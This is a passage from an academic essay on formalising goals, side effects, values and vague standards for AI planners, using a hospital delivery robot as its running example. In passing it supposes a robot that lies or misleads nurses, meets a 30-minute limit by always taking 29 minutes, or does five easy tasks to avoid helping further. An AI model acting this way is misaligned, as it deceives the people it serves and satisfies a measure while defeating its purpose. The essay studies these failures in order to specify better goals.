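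A *dont-disturb* condition forbids the agent from ever making certain facts false. A sequence of actions satisfies dont-disturb(C) if every instance of C that is true at the start is also true after each action. If C is "the fire door is clear", every fire door in the hospital that is clear when the robot sets out must stay clear after each action.

A *restore* condition allows temporary changes. A sequence satisfies restore(C) if every instance of C that is true at the start is also true at the end, unless the goal requires it to be false. For example, the robot may open cupboards as long as it closes them before it finishes.

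Unlike a maintenance goal, dont-disturb doesn't require the condition to be true from the beginning. If somebody has already blocked one of the fire doors, the robot need not clear it, but it must not block any others. An agent that does nothing satisfies every dont-disturb condition, so these conditions can never conflict with each other.

When a dont-disturb condition conflicts with the goal, the condition takes priority. If the robot can't reach ward B without blocking a fire door, it must refuse to go. A restore condition has lower priority than the goal, so the robot will leave a cupboard open if it can't complete its delivery otherwise.

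The planner checks an action's effects against the dont-disturb conditions before adding the action to a plan. Suppose it may not remove a file unless there is a backup on tape, and it is considering an action that deletes a file called paper.tex. When an effect threatens a condition, Weld and Etzioni give the planner four possible responses:

- Disavow: do nothing if the effect was already true at the start. The file still exists, so this doesn't apply here.
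- Confront: if the harmful effect occurs only under certain circumstances, make sure that they don't arise. The action always deletes the file, so this doesn't work either.
- Evade: make the effect harmless, in this case by copying the file to tape.
- Refuse: leave the action out and look for another way to free up space.

For restore conditions, the planner first finds a plan for the goal and then adds steps to clean up. This can fail if there are two ways to achieve the goal and the planner chooses the one that leaves a mess it can't clean up. Weld and Etzioni didn't encounter this problem in the cases they studied. They say this is partly because most actions in software and in kitchens can be undone.

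Their conditions and Lindner and colleagues' do-no-harm principle treat the fire door differently:

| What the robot does | Dont-disturb | Restore | Do no harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks a clear door, then clears it | violated | satisfied | satisfied |
| Clears a blocked door, then blocks it again | satisfied | satisfied | violated |

In the second row, the door wasn't clear at the start, so neither of Weld and Etzioni's conditions protects it. The do-no-harm principle protects improvements the robot has made, but it doesn't cover temporary harm. Lindner and colleagues suggest that modellers can catch temporary harm by recording it in an extra fact, as with the isolation room.

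Neither kind of condition requires the robot to stop other people from causing harm. Weld and Etzioni discuss extending both to other agents, but warn that the robot might then turn down useful work and spend all its time looking for dangers.

### Counting side effects

With dont-disturb and restore, someone still has to specify what the robot must not change. Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues (2022), in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, start from the opposite default and count every change that the goal didn't ask for. A fact is a side effect of a plan if it is true at the end but was neither true at the start nor part of the goal. A fact that was true at the start and is false at the end also produces a side effect. A plan is "fluent-preserving" if no other plan for the task has fewer side effects. ("Fluent" is another word for a fact that can change.)

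In the delivery task, serving A and then B has four side effects: the robot is at B, it is no longer at the store, it no longer carries A's medicine, and it no longer carries B's medicine. If it returns to the store, only the last two remain. The fluent-preserving plans are therefore those that end at the store. Their minimum cost is 11 instead of 6, although the hospital did not ask for the robot to return.

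Counting changes also ignores how bad they are. Suppose the robot can't get back to the store without knocking over a vase. Returning would now have three side effects, including the broken vase, but that is still fewer than the four from staying at B. Klassen and colleagues note that a modeller could give some changes more weight than others, but someone would again have to decide which changes are harmful.

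To avoid deciding this for each fact, they look at what a plan prevents other agents from doing. A plan has a goal side effect if another agent could have achieved some goal before the plan but can't achieve it afterwards. To compare plans, they give each goal in a set of possible goals a weight and add up the weights of the goals that each plan makes impossible. If each weight is the probability that an agent will pursue that goal next, the plan with the lowest total is the least likely to make that agent's goal impossible.

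In the main example, a robot truck drives to a factory and leaves oil on every square it touches, which makes the squares impassable for animals. A beaver may want to reach a tree or some wood, and a raccoon may want to reach a fountain. If each goal has a weight of 1, driving straight to the factory scores 3, because the animals can no longer achieve any of these goals. The truck can also clean up to three squares. Cleaning the right ones leaves open a path to the tree and another to the fountain, which lowers the score to 1.

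However, the raccoon has to take a different path from the one it had planned. Klassen and colleagues call it a policy side effect when an agent can no longer reach its goal by following the same instructions as before. The better route has two policy side effects, since the beaver's plan to reach the wood also fails. Measuring these effects is useful if having to change plans is itself a burden on others.

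A planner can minimise all three kinds of side effect by treating them as costs, much like missed soft goals. In *Planning to Avoid Side Effects (Technical Appendix)*, Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues (2022) prove that their translations are correct.

Goal side effects provide a reason not to kill the children even if nobody listed their survival as a goal, because killing a child prevents every goal that the child could have achieved. This works only if the model includes the children as agents whose actions require them to be alive, and if the planner considers their goals. Goal side effects also exclude harms that don't stop anyone from achieving a goal, such as brief pain or reading a patient's private letters. Locking the door has a goal side effect too if a burglar would like to enter the house later, unless the burglar's goal has a weight of 0.

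Minimising side effects never stops the robot from doing its task, as a dont-disturb condition can, because the planner compares only plans that achieve the goal. If every way of keeping the children quiet harms them, the robot will choose the one with the lowest side-effect score rather than leave them noisy.

### Whether it is enough to list the harms

Someone might object that none of this requires a new kind of test, because a longer goal is still either fulfilled or not. If the children's survival matters, the modeller should add it to the goal, along with the absence of fear, blocked doors and anything else that counts as harm.

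Work on planning gives this objection some support. Weld and Etzioni point out that planning with dont-disturb conditions can be formulated as a standard planning problem. *Classical Planning with Avoid Conditions* (Steinmetz, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022) studies formulas that must stay false throughout a plan. The paper's methods learn during the search which states inevitably lead to a violation, and in a large experiment these methods often did better than translating the condition into an ordinary planning task. A long list of harms therefore need not make planning impractical.

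Writing the list is harder. Klassen and colleagues observe that people usually design planning models by hand for particular tasks, often without the symbols needed to represent side effects. A planner can't avoid frightening the children if its model has no fact for fear. *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* (2022) argues that incomplete objectives may become an important problem for future planners that learn their models from data. Such models could contain many more facts, which would let the planner represent more side effects, but somebody would then have to go through all the facts and decide which are harmful.

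Lindner and colleagues' principles also need a list, the function *u*, and frightening the children counts as harm only if someone has given it a negative value there. The objection is therefore right that every method needs some information about what is bad. But the principles use this information differently from a goal, and the trolley cases show why that difference matters.

Pulling the lever and pushing the man leave the same people alive, so a goal that specifies only who is alive at the end cannot permit pulling and rule out pushing. If the goal is only that the five are alive, both actions are plans. If the modeller adds that the one man must be alive too, neither is.

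The modeller can get the desired verdicts by adding a fact that records whether the bystander has pushed anyone. But if the bystander could also drop the man onto the track by opening a trapdoor, the goal would permit this until somebody extended it to cover trapdoors. To know that it should cover them, that person would have to ask whether the man's death, or at least his body on the track, was a means of saving the others. The do-no-instrumental-harm principle directly forbids harm used as a means, so it can rule out the trapdoor without being extended, provided that the model describes the harm suitably.

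## Values as reasons for goals

A modeller who extends a goal to rule out trapdoors presumably does so out of concern for the man's life, but the goal contains only the resulting condition. The goal of serving both wards likewise leaves out why anyone wants them served. Several researchers have included values alongside goals in their formal models, so that the models also contain the reasons for the goals.

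### Happiness, thirst and lager

In *States, Goals and Values*, Atkinson and Bench-Capon describe an agent that walks into a bar on a hot day. Asked what it wants, the agent could say more happiness, an end to its thirst, or a pint of lager. Happiness is a value, because the agent nearly always wants it and does other things for its sake. Ending its thirst is a goal, a specific way of becoming happier now. Having a pint of lager is a condition that would meet the goal, as having water or juice would.

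A value, a goal and the condition that fulfils the goal can vary independently. In an emergency, quenching a thirst may serve survival instead of happiness, and water might then be a better choice than lager. Someone may also drink lager to get drunk. In the delivery task, the patients' health is a value, supplying ward A is a goal, and served(A) is the condition the planner tests.

Atkinson and Bench-Capon connect these levels in a scheme for arguments about what to do. The arguer describes the present situation, recommends an action, predicts its result, and names the goal the result would achieve and the value it would promote. For the robot, the argument might be that ward A is out of medicine and the robot is at the door, so it should hand the medicine over. The ward will then have its medicine, which achieves the goal of supplying the ward and promotes the value of patients' health.

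Anyone who disagrees can challenge a particular part of the argument. Atkinson and Bench-Capon list 17 questions for doing this, such as whether the action would have the stated result, whether another action would achieve the same goal, and whether a side effect would demote another value.

Suppose it is three in the morning and the delivery would wake the patients, which demotes their rest. In *Value-based Argumentation*, Atkinson and Bench-Capon hold that such an objection defeats the argument unless the audience prefers the argument's value to the objection's. A doctor who ranks health above rest can therefore accept the delivery, while a patient with the opposite ranking can reject it. They agree about what will happen but want different things, so neither has to be mistaken. However, a ranking doesn't include amounts, so if health comes first, even delivering a vitamin pill justifies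 waking the whole ward.

### Promoting a value by changing something

In the formal version, a function δ takes two states and a value, and returns + if moving from one state to the other promotes the value, − if it demotes it, and = if it is neutral. For the delivery at night:

| Change | Patients' health | Patients' rest |
|---|---|---|
| The robot travels from the store to ward A | = | = |
| It hands over the medicine, waking the patients | + | − |

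The value labels belong to changes because a state alone doesn't show whether anything has improved. In Atkinson and Bench-Capon's example, reaching a state in which you have 100 promotes wealth only if you had less than 100 before. For someone who had 150, reaching the same state is a loss. Both cases would satisfy the goal condition "has at least 100".

The trip to ward A promotes no value, since arriving there makes no patient healthier. Atkinson and Bench-Capon's scheme covers only one step ahead, so it gives the robot no argument for setting out. In *Value-Based Reasoning and Norms*, Bench-Capon lists another reason for acting that applies here, that an action can make a goal achievable on the next move. For a journey with several stages, the robot would have to look further ahead, as a planner does.

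### What people can argue about

Atkinson and Bench-Capon criticise how their earlier model represented goals. In that model, a goal was a set of basic facts that had to be true or false, much like a classical goal condition. An agent could therefore satisfy a goal in only one way. Once everyone knew the state, the goal was also "unarguably true or false", so people could no longer argue about whether the agent had achieved it.

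Their extension lets the modeller define goals in terms of the basic facts. "Thirst slaked" could have separate definitions for lager, water and juice, and satisfying any one of them would be enough. People can then argue about the definitions. If the robot leaves the medicine in the corridor, the pharmacist and the nurses may agree on where it is but disagree on whether it has been "supplied", because the pharmacist defines that as "within reach of the nurses" and the nurses define it as "in the ward's cupboard". Once they settle on a definition, however, the state again determines whether the robot has achieved the goal.

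People can also argue about whether achieving a goal promotes a value. In one of Atkinson and Bench-Capon's examples, Mary and Jane can each take a job in Australia that would make them rich and famous, but their partners would stay in Britain. Jane thinks success would make her happy, while Mary thinks living apart would make her unhappy. They may agree on all the facts and rank the same values in the same order, but they choose differently because they disagree about what happiness depends on. Each can ask the other to defend her view.

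### Before and after

The extension replaces the bare labels with rules. A rule gives a value, a condition, whether the condition holds before and after the change, and the resulting sign. For example, a change promotes health if served(A) is false before it and true after it. If no rule applies, the change is neutral. The possible combinations correspond to four kinds of goal:

| Kind of goal | Before | After | Example of the condition |
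|---|---|---|---|
| Achievement | false | true | ward A has its medicine |
| Remedy | true | false | the drinker is thirsty |
| Maintenance | true | true | the fire door is clear |
| Avoidance | false | false | the robot is in the isolation room |

A value can outlast the goals it supports. Atkinson and Bench-Capon mention someone who wants to visit New Orleans but not to live there. If the agent had a list of goals, somebody would have to delete this one on arrival and perhaps put it back after the visitor went home. If rules determine the agent's goals instead, the visit stops being an achievement goal when the visitor arrives, because the condition is already true, and it can become one again later, while the value stays the same.

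The conditions in the table are still yes-or-no. In another example, Atkinson and Bench-Capon use numbers instead. An employee works eight hours a day at 10 an hour, which brings in 80 and leaves 16 hours free. The employee regards 80 as enough money and 15 hours as enough leisure. If the employer offers a ninth hour, the employee has no reason to accept. The extra 10 doesn't promote the value of money, because the employee already has enough, and the lost hour doesn't demote leisure, because 15 hours are still enough.

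If the employer cuts the rate to 8 an hour, eight hours bring in only 64. A ninth hour would raise this to 72, which now promotes money and still leaves sufficient leisure. The pay cut therefore gives the employee a reason to work overtime. Atkinson and Bench-Capon point out that a pay rise could have the opposite effect on people who want more leisure once they have enough money.

The rules compare quantities, but each comparison has a yes-or-no answer, and the result is one of three labels. A rise from 64 to 72 gets a +, as would a rise from 64 to 6,400. The labels therefore don't show how much of one value is worth giving up for another, or which of two improvements in the same value is larger. For example, if a single value covers the health of all the patients, serving ward A alone gets the same + as serving both wards.

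### Values as orderings of states

Van der Weide, Dignum and colleagues (2009) define values as preferences, and use arguments about preferences to work out whether something promotes or demotes a value. In their *Arguing About Preferences And Decisions*, values justify goals, which in turn justify decisions, much as they do for Atkinson and Bench-Capon. The paper also allows agents who share a value to disagree about what constitutes it.

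If a value is an ordering of states from worse to better, the ordering determines the labels. A change promotes the value, and gets a +, if the new state ranks above the old one. The ordering can also compare two plans directly, by comparing their final states. Suppose ward A has 5 doses of its medicine, and one plan would raise the supply to 10 and another to 20. Both changes get a +, but an ordering by the number of doses ranks 20 above 10. The ordering still doesn't specify how much better one state is than another, so if the plan that reaches 20 is worse for the patients' rest, the hospital needs some further way to weigh the two values.

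Some sets of labels don't correspond to any ordering of states. In Atkinson and Bench-Capon's example of two trains that share a tunnel, a train can be away from the tunnel, waiting to enter it or inside it. The train cycles through these positions in that order, and each move promotes progress. An ordering would have to place waiting above away, inside above waiting, and away above inside, which is impossible. The modeller could fix this by adding the number of completed circuits to the state.

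Jane's happiness is a different exception. Under her rule, success promotes happiness even if she was already successful, so staying successful gets a +, whereas in an ordering, staying in an equally good state is neutral.

### Values as ranked formulas

Grandi, Lorini and Parker, in *Moral Planning Agents with LTL Values*, represent each value as a formula in temporal logic, which a whole trajectory either satisfies or doesn't. They sort the formulas into priority levels and compare plans one level at a time. At the highest level where two plans satisfy different values, a plan is better if it satisfies every value the other does and at least one more. If each satisfies a value that the other doesn't, neither plan is better. Alternatively, the planner can compare the number of values satisfied at each level, which makes any two plans comparable.

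Their example is a childcare robot, Rob, who shares out toys between Adam and Beth. The most important values are that Adam ends up with at least one toy and that Beth does. Below these comes respect for property, which means that nobody ever takes a toy from somebody else. Equality comes last and requires the children to end up with the same number of toys. Suppose there is only one toy, and Rob has it:

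| What Rob does | Adam has a toy | Beth has a toy | Property | Equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives it to Adam | yes | no | yes | no |
| Gives it to Beth | no | yes | yes | no |
| Keeps it | no | no | yes | yes |

The top level of the ranking makes giving the toy to either child better than keeping it. The two gifts are not comparable by the first method and are equally good by counting. If equality and the children's need for a toy swapped places in the ranking, Rob should keep the toy.

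When the children can also act and Rob doesn't know their plans, Grandi and colleagues consider comparing the best or the worst outcomes of each plan. Comparing the worst outcomes doesn't help here, because whatever Rob does, the children could block his moves and take toys from each other. Grandi and colleagues therefore also ask what Rob would be to blame for. He is to blame for violating a value if he could have prevented the violation given what the others did, or if they could not have prevented it given what he did.

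Grandi and colleagues chose priority levels over numerical weights to protect important values, so that no number of polite acts can make up for a dangerous one. But because each value is a yes-or-no formula, taking one toy from a child violates the value of property as fully as taking ten. In the earlier *Logic-Based Ethical Planning* (2022), Grandi, Lorini and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is less suited to values satisfied by degrees. They also show that comparing two given plans takes only polynomial time, while finding out whether a better plan of limited length exists is PSPACE-complete.

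The earlier paper also shows how values and goals can compete. In its example, people are blocking a robot that delivers blood in a hospital. The robot can ask them to move, which causes a delay, or sound a loud horn, which annoys them and is dangerous near an operating theatre. Its values, in order, are never to do anything dangerous and never to annoy anyone. Its goals are to reach its destination and to do so without delay. A setting called the degree of morality determines where these goals rank among the values. If the goals come last, the robot asks. If they come between the two values, as they might for an urgent operation, it uses the horn, except near the theatre. If they came first, it would use the horn even near the theatre, so Grandi and colleagues recommend excluding that setting.

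### Whether values produce goals

The modeller supplies the blood robot's goal of delivering blood separately from its values, so the values affect how the robot pursues the goal but don't explain why it should. For the philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig, this would leave out the main role of values. Totschnig holds in *Fully Autonomous AI* (2020) that a goal gets its force from the value or principle it is supposed to serve, and that it is irrelevant without such a basis.

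He uses this to argue against the view that a rational machine would never change its final goal. According to that view, the machine evaluates every action by its current goal, and giving up that goal would make achieving it less likely. Bostrom's paper-clip machine would therefore keep making paper clips whatever else it learned.

Totschnig replies that what a machine learns can change how it understands its goal. For example, once there is no paper left and nobody to use it, it is unclear whether an object shaped like a paper clip still counts as one. Precise technical terms don't remove the problem, because they depend on scientific theories that may turn out to be wrong. Someone given an instruction today about phlogiston, a substance that chemists once believed in, would have to reinterpret the instruction or give it up.

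He also argues that a machine with a general understanding of the world would know that goals need a basis in values, and would adopt only goals it considered valid. He regards this argument as incontrovertible, but it assumes that a machine that knew this would act on it. A machine could know that people justify their goals by values, and even predict which goals they would reject, without caring whether its own goal was justified. His point about interpretation avoids this difficulty, since even a machine that never questions its goal has to decide what the goal means.

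Dennis, a computer scientist, agrees that values matter for decisions and looks at how programs use them. One system vetoes an autonomous weapon's choice of targets if it would break the laws of war. Another can also make a robot consider actions it had not yet evaluated. Dennis concludes that values in programs generally constrain how a system pursues its goals rather than lead it to adopt new ones, although she sees no reason in principle why they couldn't do both. She also doubts that a machine would keep its final goal forever, because its imperfect model of the world might lead it to change the goal by mistake.

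Atkinson and Bench-Capon's rules come closer to what Totschnig wants than a veto does. Suppose the hospital adds a condition to the rule for health, so that serving ward A promotes health only if the prescription is current. When a doctor changes the prescription, the robot no longer has a reason to deliver the old medicine, so it can drop the goal without anyone deleting it. The robot can thus revise its goals in light of its values, but the modeller still supplies the values and the rules. Totschnig's machine would also work out what its values should be.

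### Beneficence

Philosophers in the Kantian tradition call beneficence, or helping others, an imperfect duty. It requires people to make others' welfare their concern but leaves them some choice about when, how and how much to help, whereas a perfect duty, such as keeping a promise, requires a particular act. Giving to charity once doesn't complete the duty of beneficence, and refusing one request for help doesn't necessarily violate it.

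Suppose the hospital wants its robot to help the nurses with small tasks between deliveries, and the nurses ask for help twenty times a month. The goal "has helped a nurse" is too weak, because the robot fulfils it with the first task. "Helps whenever a nurse asks" leaves the robot no choice. "Helps at least five times a month" leaves it some choice, but after helping five times, it could ignore a nurse who needs it to fetch a defibrillator and still fulfil the goal.

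If helping is a value, the robot has a reason to help each time, however often it has helped before. This captures how beneficence persists, but ranking the values removes the robot's choice. It must stop for every request if helpfulness ranks above punctuality, and refuse any request that would make it even a second late if helpfulness ranks below. Grandi and colleagues' first method of comparison can restore the choice by putting both values at the same level. Helping and arriving late would then be neither better nor worse than refusing and arriving on time, so the robot may do either. However, this also permits it to choose punctuality all twenty times.

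Each of those refusals would be permissible, but together they would show that helping the nurses wasn't among the robot's concerns. To detect this, the hospital needs a record of earlier requests. Bench-Capon's model of the parable of the Prodigal Son, in which a father takes back a son who has wasted his inheritance, can need a similar record. One way to balance mercy against justice in the model is to oblige the father to give food at the first request and forbid him to give it again, which requires the state to record what happened before. But this rule turns mercy into a perfect duty that the father can fulfil by giving one meal.

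A better approximation of the duty to help would combine a minimum number of tasks each month, a separate rule for emergencies, and helpfulness as a continuing value. The minimum would rule out never helping, and the value would give the robot a reason to do more. The hospital could test whether the robot had met the minimum, but meeting it would not show that the robot had fulfilled the duty. If the minimum were five, the robot could do five easy tasks early in the month just to avoid helping the nurses for the rest of it.

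### Honesty

Honesty concerns how the robot acts more than what it brings about. Suppose a nurse asks whether ward B has its medicine, and the robot falsely tells her that it does. She goes off duty, the medicine arrives an hour later, and nothing else happens as a result. In a model that doesn't represent what people say or believe, the lie leaves the state unchanged.

Bench-Capon allows a value to count against an action because performing the action itself demotes the value, which seems right for lying. But his function δ, like Atkinson and Bench-Capon's, takes only two states and a value. If lying and keeping silent start in the same state and lead to the same next state, δ must give them the same label. To distinguish them, the modeller has to give the function the action as well, or record the lie in the state.

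Grandi, Lorini and Parker's formulas can refer to actions directly. If *report* is the action of telling a nurse that ward B has its medicine, the hospital could adopt the value □(report → served(B)), which means that the robot never makes this report unless it is true. This is a rule about accuracy, however, and it gives the wrong result in several cases:

| The robot's statement | Has B got its medicine? | What the robot believes | Formula | Honest? |
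|---|---|---|---|---|
| "B has its medicine" | no | B has it | violated | yes, but mistaken |
| "B has its medicine" | yes, a nurse fetched it | B doesn't have it | satisfied | no |
| "It left the store at eleven", when the robot is stuck in a lift | no | B doesn't have it | satisfied | no, if meant to mislead |

Classical planning excludes the first two cases by assuming that the planner's information is complete and accurate. The third remains possible because it depends on what the robot aims to make the nurse believe. Grandi and colleagues note that misleading users is mostly a matter of knowledge and belief, and propose adding operators for both to their logic.

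Treating honesty as a quantity to maximize would also be a mistake. If every true statement promoted honesty, the robot would have a reason to keep stating trivial truths, such as telling nurses the time. If honesty meant minimizing the total number of lies, the robot might have to tell one lie to prevent two others. A rule against the robot's own lies avoids both problems, which fits Dennis's observation that values usually act as constraints.

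Honesty can also give the robot a new goal. Suppose it tells ward B at ten o'clock that the medicine will arrive by noon, then learns at eleven that every route is closed. It hasn't lied, because it believed what it said, and it can satisfy a ban on lying by staying silent. But an honest person in its position would call the ward, and so would have a goal that nobody had set at ten.

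## Vague standards

Suppose the hospital asks the robot to phone a ward whenever a delivery is going to be unreasonably late, and to treat patients with respect when it arrives. Nurses could follow both instructions without asking for definitions. A planner can't, because somebody first has to specify when "unreasonably late" and "respectful" become true in its model, and this can be difficult for different reasons:

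| What is unclear | Example | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| A degree | How late is the delivery? | a clock |
| A boundary | At what delay does lateness become unreasonable? | a decision about where to draw the line |
| What a word requires | Does respect require the robot to knock, or to leave the handover to a nurse? | an argument about respect |

A standard can be met to different degrees without being vague. Li, Horkoff and colleagues (2014), in *Non-functional Requirements as Qualities, with a Spice of Ontology*, discuss requirements from real software projects. One is that an administrator must be able to activate a prepaid card within 5 seconds. An activation that takes 5.7 seconds misses this limit by 0.7 seconds, and the only open question is whether the customer would accept that. Another requirement, that search results appear "in an acceptable time", sets no exact limit.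 A third is that the interface be "appealing", and users can disagree about that even if they agree on every measurement.

Two nurses may agree that a delay is unreasonable if a patient has waited too long for something urgent, and be unsure only how long is too long. They could disagree more deeply about respect. One might think it means knocking and waiting for an answer, while the other thinks a machine shouldn't hand medicine to a frightened patient at all. Setting a threshold wouldn't settle this dispute, because they don't agree on what to measure. Atkinson and Bench-Capon's model allows arguments about definitions, but a planner needs the result of the argument before it can test whether a goal is fulfilled.

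### Minute by minute

Suppose ward B expects its medicine at noon. The following argument seems to show that no delay is ever unreasonable:

1. A delay of 0 minutes is not unreasonable.
2. If a delay of *n* minutes is not unreasonable, neither is a delay of *n* + 1 minutes.
3. So a delay of 300 minutes is not unreasonable.

The conclusion follows from the premises in 300 small steps, but it is false, because nobody would accept a five-hour delay. Philosophers call this kind of argument a sorites, after the Greek word for heap, because taking away one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else.

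The second premise is the obvious one to reject, but in ordinary logic this means accepting that, for some number *n*, a delay of *n* minutes is not unreasonable and a delay of *n* + 1 minutes is. Some philosophers accept this and add that nobody can know what the number is. Others think the word "unreasonable" allows many cut-offs, perhaps anywhere from 15 to 60 minutes, and that a statement is definitely true only if it is true under all of them. On this view, a 10-minute delay is definitely not unreasonable, a two-hour delay definitely is, and a 40-minute delay is neither. "There is a last acceptable minute" is true under every cut-off, although no particular minute is definitely the last. A modeller cannot get a specific cut-off from either view.

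The modeller can set the limit at 30 minutes. Every delivery then either passes or fails, and a delay of 31 minutes fails. The hospital can explain why it needs a limit (the robot has to know when to phone) and why the limit is around half an hour (nurses start looking for the medicine about then). But it has no reason for choosing 30 instead of 29 or 31. It would have one if the only nurse allowed to receive the medicine went off duty at 12:30, because nobody could receive it after that.

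An arbitrary limit can still be a good one, because everyone can know it in advance and the robot can't justify exceeding it one minute at a time. But the limit doesn't explain why a delay is unreasonable. A patient who waited 29 minutes has nearly the same complaint as one who waited 31 minutes in the same pain, because the pain is the reason for the complaint.

### Why a number doesn't settle it

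Replacing the limit with a degree may seem better. For example, a delay of up to 10 minutes could be reasonable to degree 1, with the degree then falling by 0.02 a minute until it reaches 0 at 60 minutes. A delay of 35 minutes would then be reasonable to degree 0.5.

Degrees of fulfilment explain why each step of the sorites looks harmless, since no step lowers the degree by more than 0.02, while 50 of them take it from 1 to 0. They also reduce the damage from drawing the line slightly too early or too late. If a delivery in good time is worth 10 and the limit is 30 minutes, the 31st minute of delay lowers the worth from 10 to 0. If the worth falls with the degree, that minute lowers it by only 0.2.

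But the modeller has had to make more arbitrary choices than before. Nobody has a reason for starting to lower the degree after 10 minutes rather than 9, or for giving 35 minutes a degree of 0.5 rather than 0.6. The boundary between fully reasonable and not quite fully reasonable is also as sharp as the old one. And the robot still has to either phone or not phone. If it phones when the degree drops below 0.5, the hospital has set a limit of 35 minutes.

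Degrees also fit some vague statements badly. Fuzzy logic, which reasons with degrees of truth, usually gives "not φ" a degree of 1 minus that of φ, and "φ and ψ" the lower of the two degrees. If "a delay of 35 minutes is reasonable" has a degree of 0.5, then "a delay of 35 minutes is reasonable and it is not reasonable" also has a degree of 0.5, even though it contradicts itself. Progress scales for goals leave a similar gap, because somebody has to decide how much progress is enough.

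The robot could instead carry on if the delay is under 15 minutes, phone if it is over 60, and ask a nurse in between. Both limits are still arbitrary, but setting one slightly wrong would at worst make the robot ask an unnecessary question or fail to ask about a borderline case. This suits a vague standard better than a single limit does, provided that a nurse is free to answer.

None of this helps much when the standard is respect, because people have to agree on what makes a delivery respectful before they can say that one was respectful to degree 0.7.

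### Softgoals in requirements engineering

Requirements engineering means finding out what people want from a system and writing it down so that others can build it. Its researchers have long dealt with aims such as security, speed and ease of use, which they call non-functional requirements to distinguish them from functions such as charging interest. In 1992, John Mylopoulos, Lawrence Chung and Brian Nixon proposed the NFR Framework, which represents each of these aims as a softgoal, an aim with no clear-cut criterion of fulfilment. A softgoal may be essential, unlike a soft goal in planning, which is optional but has an exact condition for fulfilment.

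*The NFR Framework in Action*, a chapter of a later book on the method, says that developers "satisfice" these aims rather than satisfy them, because meeting them is "often a matter of degree, not a binary true-false decision". The word comes from Simon, who used the example of a house seller with a minimum price, but a developer using the NFR Framework can judge that a system is secure enough without having set a minimum.

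The developer draws a graph with the main aims at the top, more specific aims below them, and possible design choices at the bottom. Links show how each choice affects an aim. The common links come in four strengths:

| Link | Meaning | Effect on the aim if the choice is adopted | Effect if it is rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make | enough to achieve the aim | satisficed | denied |
| Help | partly supports it | weakly satisficed | weakly denied |
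| Hurt | partly works against it | weakly denied | weakly satisficed |
| Break | enough to defeat it | denied | weakly satisficed |

Suppose the hospital wants respectful deliveries and decides that these require both privacy and short waits. It adopts a locked drawer that opens only for the right patient's wristband. The drawer makes privacy but hurts short waits. The hospital also lets the robot use the staff lift, which helps short waits, and rejects a proposal that the robot call out patients' names, which would break privacy. The labelling procedure works upwards from these choices:

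1. The drawer and the lift count as satisficed because the hospital has adopted them, and calling out names counts as denied.
2. Privacy gets "satisficed" from the drawer and "weakly satisficed" from the rejected proposal. These agree, so privacy is satisficed.
3. Short waits gets "weakly denied" from the drawer and "weakly satisficed" from the lift. These conflict, so the procedure stops and asks a person for a label.
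4. If the drawer adds ten seconds and the lift saves three minutes, the developer will probably choose "satisficed". Both parts of the main aim are then satisficed, and so is "respectful deliveries".

If many patients can't hold a wristband up to the drawer, the developer may choose "denied" in the fourth step, and then the main aim is denied too. The graph is the same in both cases. It shows where the conflict is and what depends on it, but the links contain no amounts that could resolve the conflict.

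The chapter's example is a system for credit card accounts. Indexing the data and storing it uncompressed both improve the response time, while checking each user's access rights worsens it. The developer judges the response time good enough because, with some optimisation, the checks won't slow the system much. The graph records this reason as a claim that others can later dispute, for instance if the number of daily sales rises sharply. At the end, some main aims, including security, still have no label because the developer needs more information or has to settle further conflicts.

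The method also looks for effects that nobody listed by comparing the graph with a catalogue of known side effects. In the example, this adds user-friendliness as an aim, because asking customers for additional identification would make the system less user-friendly, which the developer had not considered. Classical goals include no similar check. But the catalogue contains only effects that someone has noticed before, so the first hospital to use delivery robots couldn't have learned from it that the robots frighten patients.

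### Putting a criterion back

Li and colleagues, including Mylopoulos, argue that vague wording makes it hard to assess whether a system meets a requirement, and that non-functional requirements have been difficult to treat formally since the 1970s. They also think the NFR Framework drew the line between vague and precise requirements in the wrong place, because functional requirements can be vague too. For example, "Upon request, the system shall schedule a meeting" leaves open whether people can ask for meetings at weekends and what happens in a power cut. They consider aims without a criterion useful at the start of a project, when people have not yet worked out what they want, but think developers should replace them later.

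Their replacement has two steps. First, a quality goal names a quality, the thing that has it and the region where its value should lie, as in "processing time (file search): acceptable". Then a quality constraint replaces the vague region with a measurable one, as in "processing time (file search): ≤ 8 sec". For the delivery task, "delay (delivery): reasonable" could become "delay (delivery): ≤ 30 minutes".

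Many requirements are too strict to meet in practice, so Li and colleagues add three operators that relax them:

- Universality requires something in only a percentage of cases. A website that must be available all year could instead be available 99.5 per cent of the time, which allows about 44 hours of failures.
- Gradability accepts a value that is nearly in the required region, or in it to a stated degree.
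- Agreement requires that a certain share of people judge the requirement to be met. "Appealing" could become "80 per cent of the callers and supervisors find it appealing".

The operators serve different purposes, so a developer can combine them, for example by requiring that 95 per cent of activations take nearly 5 seconds or less. But some of the resulting requirements don't suit a planner. Whether 95 per cent of deliveries arrive within half an hour, for instance, depends on a whole series of deliveries, not on a single plan.

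Li and colleagues suggest using similar systems to find a figure for a word like "easy". If a meeting scheduler should be easy to learn, the developer can measure how long people take to learn other schedulers and use the average. This gives the figure some basis, but an average doesn't show what is acceptable. If every hospital's robots were an hour late, an hour's delay would count as reasonable by this method.

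Li and colleagues tested the approach on 370 non-functional requirements from 15 projects, which they broke down into 481 statements. They classed 143 of these as vague and 333 as measurable, and a statement could belong to more than one class. In one of the projects, a meeting scheduler, they expressed all 58 quality goals in their language. This supports their claim that the language is expressive enough, but because they did the rewriting themselves, it doesn't show whether the people who wanted the scheduler would have accepted the new wording.

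The replacement loses at least some of the graph's reasoning. Li and colleagues call the help, hurt, make and break links indispensable for weighing one aim against another, but they leave it to later work to combine these links fully with measurable constraints.

A number can also replace the goal it was meant to serve. If the limit is 30 minutes, a robot that takes 29 minutes for every delivery always meets it, though the nurses may find this unreasonable. Li and colleagues' notation offers some protection because it keeps the original goal and records that the constraint is a way of making that goal measurable. Someone who sees that "reasonable" has become "≤ 30 minutes" can ask whether the number still makes sense, but a planner given only the number cannot check it against the original goal.

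The agreement operator works worst when people dispute what a word means. Suppose 80 per cent of patients say that the robot treats them with respect, which is enough to meet the requirement, and the other 20 per cent are mostly patients who don't speak the language it uses. The minority may well be right about respect. A survey of what people think respect requires is good evidence of what it does require, but it can't settle a disagreement between them. Counting works better for "appealing", since an interface that most users find appealing has nearly everything anyone wanted from it.

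### From a principle to a planner's input

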